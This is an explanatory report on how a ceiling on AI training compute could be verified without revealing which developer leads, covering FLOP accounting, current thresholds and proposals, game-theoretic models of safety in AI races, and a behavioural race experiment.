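# Verifying a ceiling on AI training compute without revealing which developer is ahead

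## What must be checked and what must stay hidden

A compute ceiling is a limit on how much computation any developer may use to train an AI model. Models tend to improve when developers train them with more computation, and the amount used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010 (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). People who fear that humans will lose control of AI systems have therefore proposed keeping training below a fixed amount of computation.

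Such a limit needs checking because each developer could gain by secretly exceeding it while the others complied. But anyone who inspects the records of a training run learns how large it was, and so roughly how advanced the developer is. In some models of technology races, rivals who also learn this cut safety work to keep up, though other models give the opposite result. The problem is to confirm that every developer is under the limit without revealing which is closest to it.

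### Counting the operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens it to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

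There are two ways to arrive at the total, and the European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. One starts from the model. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. Hence:

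training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active parameters count.

The other way starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. At 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 H100s would take about 88 days to reach the same 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

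An inspector with both sets of records can check one against the other, but the two sets expose different secrets. The first formula needs the size of the model and of its training data, while the second needs the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but not the model's design.

Neither formula specifies which work counts towards the total. After pre-training, the main run, developers refine a model with further training on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to its compute. The largest addition they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. They wrote in 2024, before long runs of reinforcement learning became routine. The Commission's count includes fine-tuning and the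 production of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want to count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded training runs and any stronger "teacher" model whose outputs it uses. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a cautionary example. DeepSeek put the direct cost of its V3 model at under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of R1, V3's teacher model.

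Such differences may hardly matter for a reporting rule, and Heim and Koessler say that the exact method is not critical when compute is growing fourfold a year. It becomes critical under a ceiling. The model in the example complies with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP if only pre-training counts, but including the additional 14 per cent for later training brings it to 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the limit.

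### Thresholds in law and ceilings on paper

The laws now in force set *compute thresholds* rather than a ceiling. A developer may train a model with more compute than the threshold, but legal duties then apply. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it carries "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains.

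California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Those companies must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports.

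Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. A developer flagged by mistake faces some extra paperwork. Under a ceiling, no closer look follows, and whether the developer has broken the rule depends only on the compute figure.

Proposals for a real ban go back at least to Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1, at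 about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would already be over the limit. To stop developers from using unusual number formats to lower their count, the agreement would use either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

This plan does little to hide who is ahead. Before a monitored run begins, the relevant government must report the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and a central technical body passes information about declared runs to both governments. Scher and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive information among the plan's risks. Leakage would do less harm under their plan than under most others, because they would also restrict research into better algorithms, and developers would have less of a lead to conceal if the race stopped. It would matter more under a higher ceiling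 where developers were still competing.

### What was on the table by December 2026

Calls for restraint in AI development multiplied in 2026, but most did not specify a numerical limit. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The statement, reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but does not request a pause or give a limit in FLOP. The signatories agreed on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the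 tools should take, and describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred planning to panicking.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea within days, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

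Later that month the two governments did agree to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, compares their announcements. The US calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls them an "AI Dialogue". In both announcements, the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both include a channel for reporting incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting that another aim was to share good practice in testing advanced models.

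Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put this in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). These accounts do not mention a limit on training compute.

The late-autumn proposals were more concrete, but they also did not target the size of a training run. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies and might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* contrasts this with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI outright.

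In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company limit the share of its computing used to improve capabilities and publish the breakdown. In their illustration, the share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Publication is part of the design, so rivals would also see the breakdown.

### Three requirements

A check involves a *prover*, the developer that must show compliance, and a *verifier*, the party that checks it. The verifier needs to know about the developer's *conduct*, meaning what it does under the agreement: did it stay below the ceiling? The developer's *standing* is its position relative to its rivals, both the order and the size of the gaps. A good check establishes conduct and gives away as little as possible about standing. That comes to three requirements:

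1. A developer that kept below the ceiling passes.
2. A developer that exceeded it fails, except with a small stated probability. (This property is called *soundness*.)
3. Nobody who should not know the standings learns them from the check.

Any two of these requirements are easy to meet. A verifier that passes everyone without inspecting anything never fails an honest developer and leaks nothing, while one that fails everyone catches every cheat and also leaks nothing. Publishing complete records can satisfy the first two requirements but exposes what should stay hidden. Meeting all three is difficult. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the tension as a trade-off between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as a computing site's location or capacity may reveal strategic information.

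Measurement error also makes the first two requirements conflict. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ FLOP and the verifier's estimate can be wrong by 5 per cent in either direction. An honest developer right at the limit may get a reading of 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the verifier has to pass readings up to that level. But a developer that cheats by using 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP may get a reading slightly below 1.05 × 10²⁶ and pass too. An honest developer can avoid being wrongly failed by staying well below the ceiling, but it then gives up training compute that the ceiling allows.

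Sensitive information about a developer could leak to rivals, the verifier or the public. Rivals can act on it directly by speeding up, copying a plan or deciding that they have time to spare. The verifier may need to see some of it to do its job, but its staff could talk, change employers or be hacked. The public includes investors, customers and governments outside the agreement, and whatever reaches the public also reaches rivals.

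The verifier can itself be a rival. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would check the other side's developers while backing its own, so giving the verifier a figure would reveal it to a rival. A notification to the European AI Office need not inform a rival, because the Office trains no competing frontier model.

### Four developers under one ceiling

Four invented developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, are subject to a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each has trained one large model and stayed within the ceiling. Cedar's model is the one from the worked example above. The verifier could publish the exact compute figures, place each developer in a band whose top is ten times its bottom, or announce only a pass or a fail.

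| Developer | Exact figure | Band | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Pass |
| Birch | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Pass |
| Cedar | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Pass |
| Dogwood | 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Pass |

The exact figures reveal the developers' full order and the size of every gap. Dogwood has used 4.9 times as much compute as Alder, a lead of about fourteen months if compute grows fourfold a year. Its lead over Cedar is about three weeks. The figures also reveal how much room each developer has left, which a rival would want to know when planning its next year. Alder can still train a model five times larger, while Dogwood has used 98 per cent of its allowance and will have to look elsewhere for further gains.

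With bands, all four developers look alike, though this is partly luck. A reader learns that each developer's compute is less than ten times any other's, but learns nothing about their order. If Alder had used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have appeared alone in the band below, which would have shown that it was last. Its real figure would also have put it alone in the lower band if the band edges had been at 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. Bands also reveal more over time, because readers can see when a developer moves from one band to the next.

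A bare pass reveals even less, because any amount below the ceiling would produce it. A newcomer that had used 10²² FLOP would get the same result as Dogwood. A fail reveals more. If Dogwood trained for another 3 per cent, it would reach 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fail, and everyone who saw the result would know that it had used more compute than the three developers that passed. A cheat perhaps has little claim to secrecy, but an honest developer that failed through measurement error would be exposed in much the same way, and its rivals could draw the wrong conclusion.

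Repeated testing is the larger danger. A verifier that tests the same run against several ceilings can halve the range of possible totals with each answer. Seven answers would narrow Dogwood's total to a range smaller than 1 per cent of the ceiling. An agreement that relies on pass-or-fail answers therefore has to fix in advance which questions the verifier may ask, and how often.

### What training compute leaves out

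Even someone who knew the exact figures could not be certain which developer is ahead. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, as Slaughter and May note. A developer that used less compute can still have the more capable model, which would reverse the order in the table.

One reason is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If Birch's methods were a year ahead of Dogwood's, Birch would achieve as much with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP as Dogwood would with 1.8 × 10²⁶, and Birch would lead. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

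Post-training has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler report that it can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Two developers at opposite ends of that range would differ by a factor of four, more than the gap between Birch and Dogwood.

Casper and colleagues point out that data written by people are expensive but take no computation to produce, so a developer that buys the best data gains an advantage that a FLOP count does not measure. The training total also excludes inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Some models do better when they work on a problem for longer, so a developer with spare chips can get better results from the same trained model.

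Outsiders judge developers largely by the products they can try, which may lag behind the models a company has in house. The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing a pre-release model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol. A compute figure for such a model would be a poor measure of its abilities, but rivals could still learn from the figure that a large new model existed.

A ceiling makes algorithms, data and post-training more important, because once Cedar and Dogwood are both close to the limit, neither can pull far ahead by training a bigger model. An inspector who reads the training code to confirm the number of operations will also see much of this other work. A developer near the ceiling may therefore have more reason to protect its code than its operation count.

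## Formal models of races: when knowledge of rivals raises or lowers risk

Hiding which developer is ahead is worthwhile only if developers take more risks when they know. Game theorists have studied this question with models in which each competitor chooses its best response to what the others do. In an early model of an AI race, secrecy about capabilities often makes a disaster less likely. Later models qualify this result and sometimes reverse it, because competitors who can observe each other can also give up a hopeless race or hold each other to a promise.

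### A race in which precautions cost speed

The model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several developers compete to build the first powerful AI system. Chance gives each a capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. Each developer then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold it back, so its score in the race is

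score = c − s

The developer with the highest score wins and builds the system. The system works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the developer does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

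Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, and the maximum µ determines how often that makes up for a gap in capability. If µ is 10, it seldom does. If µ is 0.5, the weakest developer can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. They consider three cases: no developer knows any capability, even its own; each developer knows only its own (private knowledge); or every developer knows everyone's (public knowledge). The results for n developers are below, where x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-placed developer.

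| Knowledge | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

The first row follows from weighing two effects of cutting a developer's safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/µ. But its own victory also becomes more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning, or ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). With private knowledge, the developer weighs the same two effects given its own capability x, and stronger developers choose more safety.

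With public knowledge, the leader has to worry about the developer just behind it. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second developer starts Δ lower, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety below s − Δ, which makes winning worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e. So Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second developer a reason to overtake.

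For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead under full enmity keeps a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.6. In a dead heat, the lead, Δ, is zero, so safety is also zero at any level of enmity above zero.

### Two developers

With two developers the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No knowledge | Private | Public |
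|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

At e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is exactly 1/3 with private knowledge and 5/12 with public knowledge, so secrecy lowers it by only 1/12. When two capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 4/3 and the gap between them averages 2/3. With private knowledge, the winner's safety is half its capability, so it averages 2/3. With public knowledge, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead also averages 2/3, but leads greater than 1 add no further safety, so average safety is only 7/12.

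At e = 0.5 and µ = 1 the order reverses. The average lead is only 1/3, but with half the enmity the leader can keep twice its lead as safety, so average safety is again 7/12. Under private knowledge, the milder enmity raises the winner's safety much less, from its capability divided by 2 to its capability divided by 1.5. Its safety then averages 4/9, for a risk of 0.56. Knowing the gap lowers risk here because a trailing developer that does not much mind losing will not try to overtake once it can see how much safety it would have to give up.

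Hiding standings is therefore safer in some races and more dangerous in others. At µ = 2, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when enmity is above about 0.29. At µ = 1, public knowledge is safer at any enmity below 1. Secrecy helps most when capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. At e = 1 and µ = 4, for example, the risk is 0.08 with private knowledge and 0.23 with public knowledge. With private knowledge, only weak developers take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every developer is weak. With n developers, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. With public knowledge, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two developers are close, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

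The number of developers also matters. With five developers, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is 0.67 whether or not standings are hidden. At µ = 5, hiding standings lowers the risk from 0.39 to 0.17.

In all these cases, developers are at least as safe knowing nothing as they are with more information, but no monitor can put them in that state. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to it, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. A developer today knows how much compute it has used and how well its own models perform. A monitor that hides these figures can at best keep developers in the private case, so the relevant comparison for a ceiling is between the last two columns. Even between those two, Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy only when capability or enmity is high and sharing when both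 are low, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### When the better developer can lose

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states. Each has a performance k, equal to its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with probability

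exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is called *decisiveness*. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 1, a lead of 0.5 in performance wins 62 per cent of the time, and at m = 6 it wins 95 per cent of the time. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, and the results match those of the 2013 model.

Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners by different amounts under public and private knowledge. The temptation is strongest for two states that know they are level, because a small cut in safety, δ, raises the chance of winning by about mδ/4, where m is decisiveness. As m falls, so does that gain, and both states quickly become more careful. With private knowledge, neither state knows whether the race is close, and on average it is not, so at high m a little more luck hardly changes either state's choice. In one simulation, Emery-Xu and colleagues fix one state's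 capability at 0.5 and vary the other's. When decisiveness drops from unlimited to 5, the winner's expected safety rises much faster with public knowledge than with private.

As a result, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the order changes at m = 6, a threshold specific to this example. With the same µ and enmity, the formulas of the 2013 model give a risk of about 0.495 for both private and public knowledge, so the difference nearly disappears again as m becomes very large.

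For unlimited decisiveness there is an exact condition. If µ is at least 1 + e, the 2013 formulas make public knowledge riskier than private when

µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e)

The August 2023 manuscript has a cube in place of the first square, apparently by mistake. With the cube, public knowledge would be safer at e = 1 and µ = 2, where the formulas give 5/12 versus 1/3.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end or when a new technology refines an old one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. They also illustrate the model with the missile gap, when the United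 States raced because it wrongly believed it was far behind, and with Sputnik, which revealed that the race was close and sped it up. By their reasoning, a developer that can predict what another tenfold increase in compute will achieve is in a more decisive race than one waiting for a new idea.

In a further extension, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests before anyone won. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. In the simulations, the danger rises under all three states of knowledge as the loser's share of the responsibility grows. Several AI companies already run powerful systems internally, so all the figures above, which assume that only the winner can cause harm, probably understate the danger.

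### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

The models so far deal with what developers know about who is ahead. An agreement also depends on what they know about their rivals' actions, and the two-firm model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more useful for this. The paper starts from remarks made at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

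Both firms in the model advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end all profits for good, and this danger depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. When the danger is great enough, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does.

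Past a certain point, the extra profit from continuing no longer covers the risk, even if the rival stands still. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop as well.

Suppose instead that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, averaging 1/ω units of time. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and meanwhile the danger continues. If ω is too low, stopping first never pays against a rival that races until it hears the news, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant danger, the dividing line is

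ω = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh use r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which puts the line at 1/15, or an average detection delay of 15 units. This standard is very lenient, because if a firm keeps racing in this example, disaster comes after one unit on average. Stopping is attractive even when the chance of a safe stop is small, because a safe stop is worth 10 times current profits and endless racing only about 1.2 times. Above the line, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. If detection is fast, the firms also overshoot the ideal stopping point only briefly, roughly in proportion to the delay.

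All of this assumes that each firm trusts the other to act rationally. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops. Rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, since a rational rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm a reason to break the agreed date and keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm loses little by waiting when proof comes quickly, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

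The effect is clearest when trust is low, where better monitoring first rules out early stopping and then makes it possible again. This example uses odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, a probability of about 8 per cent, and the same values as before. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can stop together at the start, though endless racing is also an equilibrium. If it takes between 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting for proof undermines the agreed date and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first can be worthwhile, so early stopping is possible again.

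At least for these values, this happens only in a narrow range, when the probability of rationality is between about 7 and 12 per cent. A firm that assigns a higher probability never passes through the bad middle range as detection improves. At 8 per cent, even instant detection leaves up to a 30 per cent chance that two rational firms race for ever. Below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection helps.

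The most important feature of this model for designing a check is its signal, which shows only that a rival has stopped, not when it stopped. A verifier that quickly confirmed a stop, without revealing how advanced anyone was, would give the firms all the information they need.

### Hidden progress between releases

A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Two firms therefore run no risk if they stay level with safety research by both moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

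A firm's internal models stay hidden until it deploys them, after a delay L. In that time, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g). Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and survives at any delay when the danger is high enough. In between, pacing is possible only if firms reveal their progress before a maximum delay has passed. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, with a discount rate of 3 and g = 0.5. If the danger is a constant 0.75 per unit of time whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, the maximum delay is about 0.27 units, by which time a cheating firm would have a secret lead of 0.13.

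Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Their model doesn't address whether to hide which firm is ahead, because its two firms start level and stay level as long as both comply. Each firm keeps pacing while everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and races otherwise. An evaluator who reported only that a firm had kept to the agreed speed would give its rival enough information to follow this strategy. It is less clear whether that would be enough for firms that start far apart, because the one behind may want to catch up before it agrees to any common speed.

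### Pacts that depend on the size of the gap

Some bargains require information about the gap between the leader and its rival. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the country that is behind stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

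Sharing knowledge with the laggard can stop a race when paying it would not. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a reason to honour it.

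Whether the deal holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. When incremental, near-term advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When such advances are worth more and the prize for coming first is large, the two can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small for the deal to hold.

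The parties may therefore have to know roughly how far apart they are before they can tell whether a deal would last. In the basic model, they know everything about each other's actions. In extensions to the model, the deal can survive when neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but that result concerns compliance, and the deal still depends on the gap. Sharing research would also reveal information about the leader's position. In one arrangement that Stafford and Trager suggest, the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date, from which the laggard could work out where the leader stood then. A trusted go-between might examine both sides and announce only that the gap was suitable, but the laggard would still learn that it was neither hopelessly behind nor almost level.

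A simple ceiling on compute requires less than this, since each developer only has to stay under a fixed number. But developers may refuse to sign unless they know which of them the ceiling will hold back.

### A ceiling that everyone reaches

None of these papers models a ceiling on training compute. The following is an inference from the 2013 model's assumptions, not a published result.

Take two developers with full enmity and µ = 2, and suppose a ceiling cuts any capability above a certain level down to that level. The rest of the model stays the same. The probabilities of disaster become:

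| Ceiling on capability | Standings hidden | Standings public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With the ceiling at 1, each developer has an even chance of reaching it. A quarter of the time both do, so Δ is zero and, if standings are public, the winner takes no precautions. Hiding the standings no longer helps on average. A developer at the ceiling cannot see its rival's position, but it knows there is an even chance that they are level. In equilibrium it chooses a safety level between 0.25 and 0.5, whereas without the ceiling it would have chosen one between 0.5 and 1. If the ceiling were so low that everyone reached it, everyone would know the race was tied, whatever the monitor kept secret.

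In the 2013 model, danger comes only from the winner's carelessness, so a weak system is as dangerous as a strong one built with the same care. A ceiling is meant to prevent the strong system. The model leaves out that benefit, so it does not show that ceilings cause disasters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far capability is ahead of safety research, so a ceiling that held capability back would reduce the danger directly.

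Luck also weakens this result. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two exactly level competitors do not give up all precautions. If one of them cuts its safety level s by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4, where m is the decisiveness of the race. Winning is worth es, and the cut adds δ/2 in danger, so the gain and the loss are equal at s = 2/(me). Under full enmity, level competitors therefore keep complete safety when m is 2 or less, and a third of it when m is 6. A ceiling might make the race less decisive, because with compute capped, the winner is more likely to be the one that finds a better algorithm, and such discoveries are harder to predict. If so, a tie would be less dangerous than the table suggests.

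Developers at the ceiling would still not be fully tied, because their algorithms, data and post-training would differ. Those differences would account for what remains of Δ.

Three assumptions limit how far these results apply to real developers. First, capability in the 2013 model is fixed from the start, whereas a real company that learns it is behind can raise money, hire people or buy chips, and may not need to change its safety work. Second, there is a single prize, whereas AI companies sell one model after another, and a company that comes second this year still has customers and another chance next year. The enmity that the formulas require may therefore be much lower in ordinary commerce than in a contest for lasting military superiority. Third, everyone chooses once and simultaneously, so nobody can respond to a rival's carelessness or reward its restraint. Firms in *Cooperating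 against Catastrophe* sustain pacing through such responses, starting from a tie, which is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model. Laboratory tests such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) let players respond to each other, but the players are people in short games rather than companies.

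## Behavioural experiments on falling behind

The race models assume that competitors work out their best response and follow it. Several experiments have found that people take more risks when they can see that they are behind. But few have tested whether hiding the standings from some players makes them behave more safely. Those that hid scores mostly measured how hard people worked, not how careful they were.

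### An AI race between two players

The closest experiment to the AI case is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them. Each player played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

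The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid 1 point each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and 2.4 against 0.6 if only one chose Unsafe. At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

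Even with the highest cap, a single Unsafe move could greatly raise a player's average score, because the player who finishes ahead takes the whole prize however small the lead, as in the 2013 race model. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and get 59 points each, with no risk. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one round, that player finishes half a step ahead with 110.4 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. The other player gets 8.6.

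### What predicted Unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under either cap, and their choices among six gambles before the race did not predict how they played it. A group added later, with a 10 per cent cap, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

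The other findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed, so they are more likely to be flukes. The findings come from regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round has a coefficient of about 0.6 for a player who had just chosen Safe (p about 0.002, where p is the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if there were no effect). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. But the type of regression the researchers registered in advance gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057), so the effect is less certain than the first figure suggests. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also chose Unsafe more often later, though this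 link is weaker when the regression controls for recent moves.

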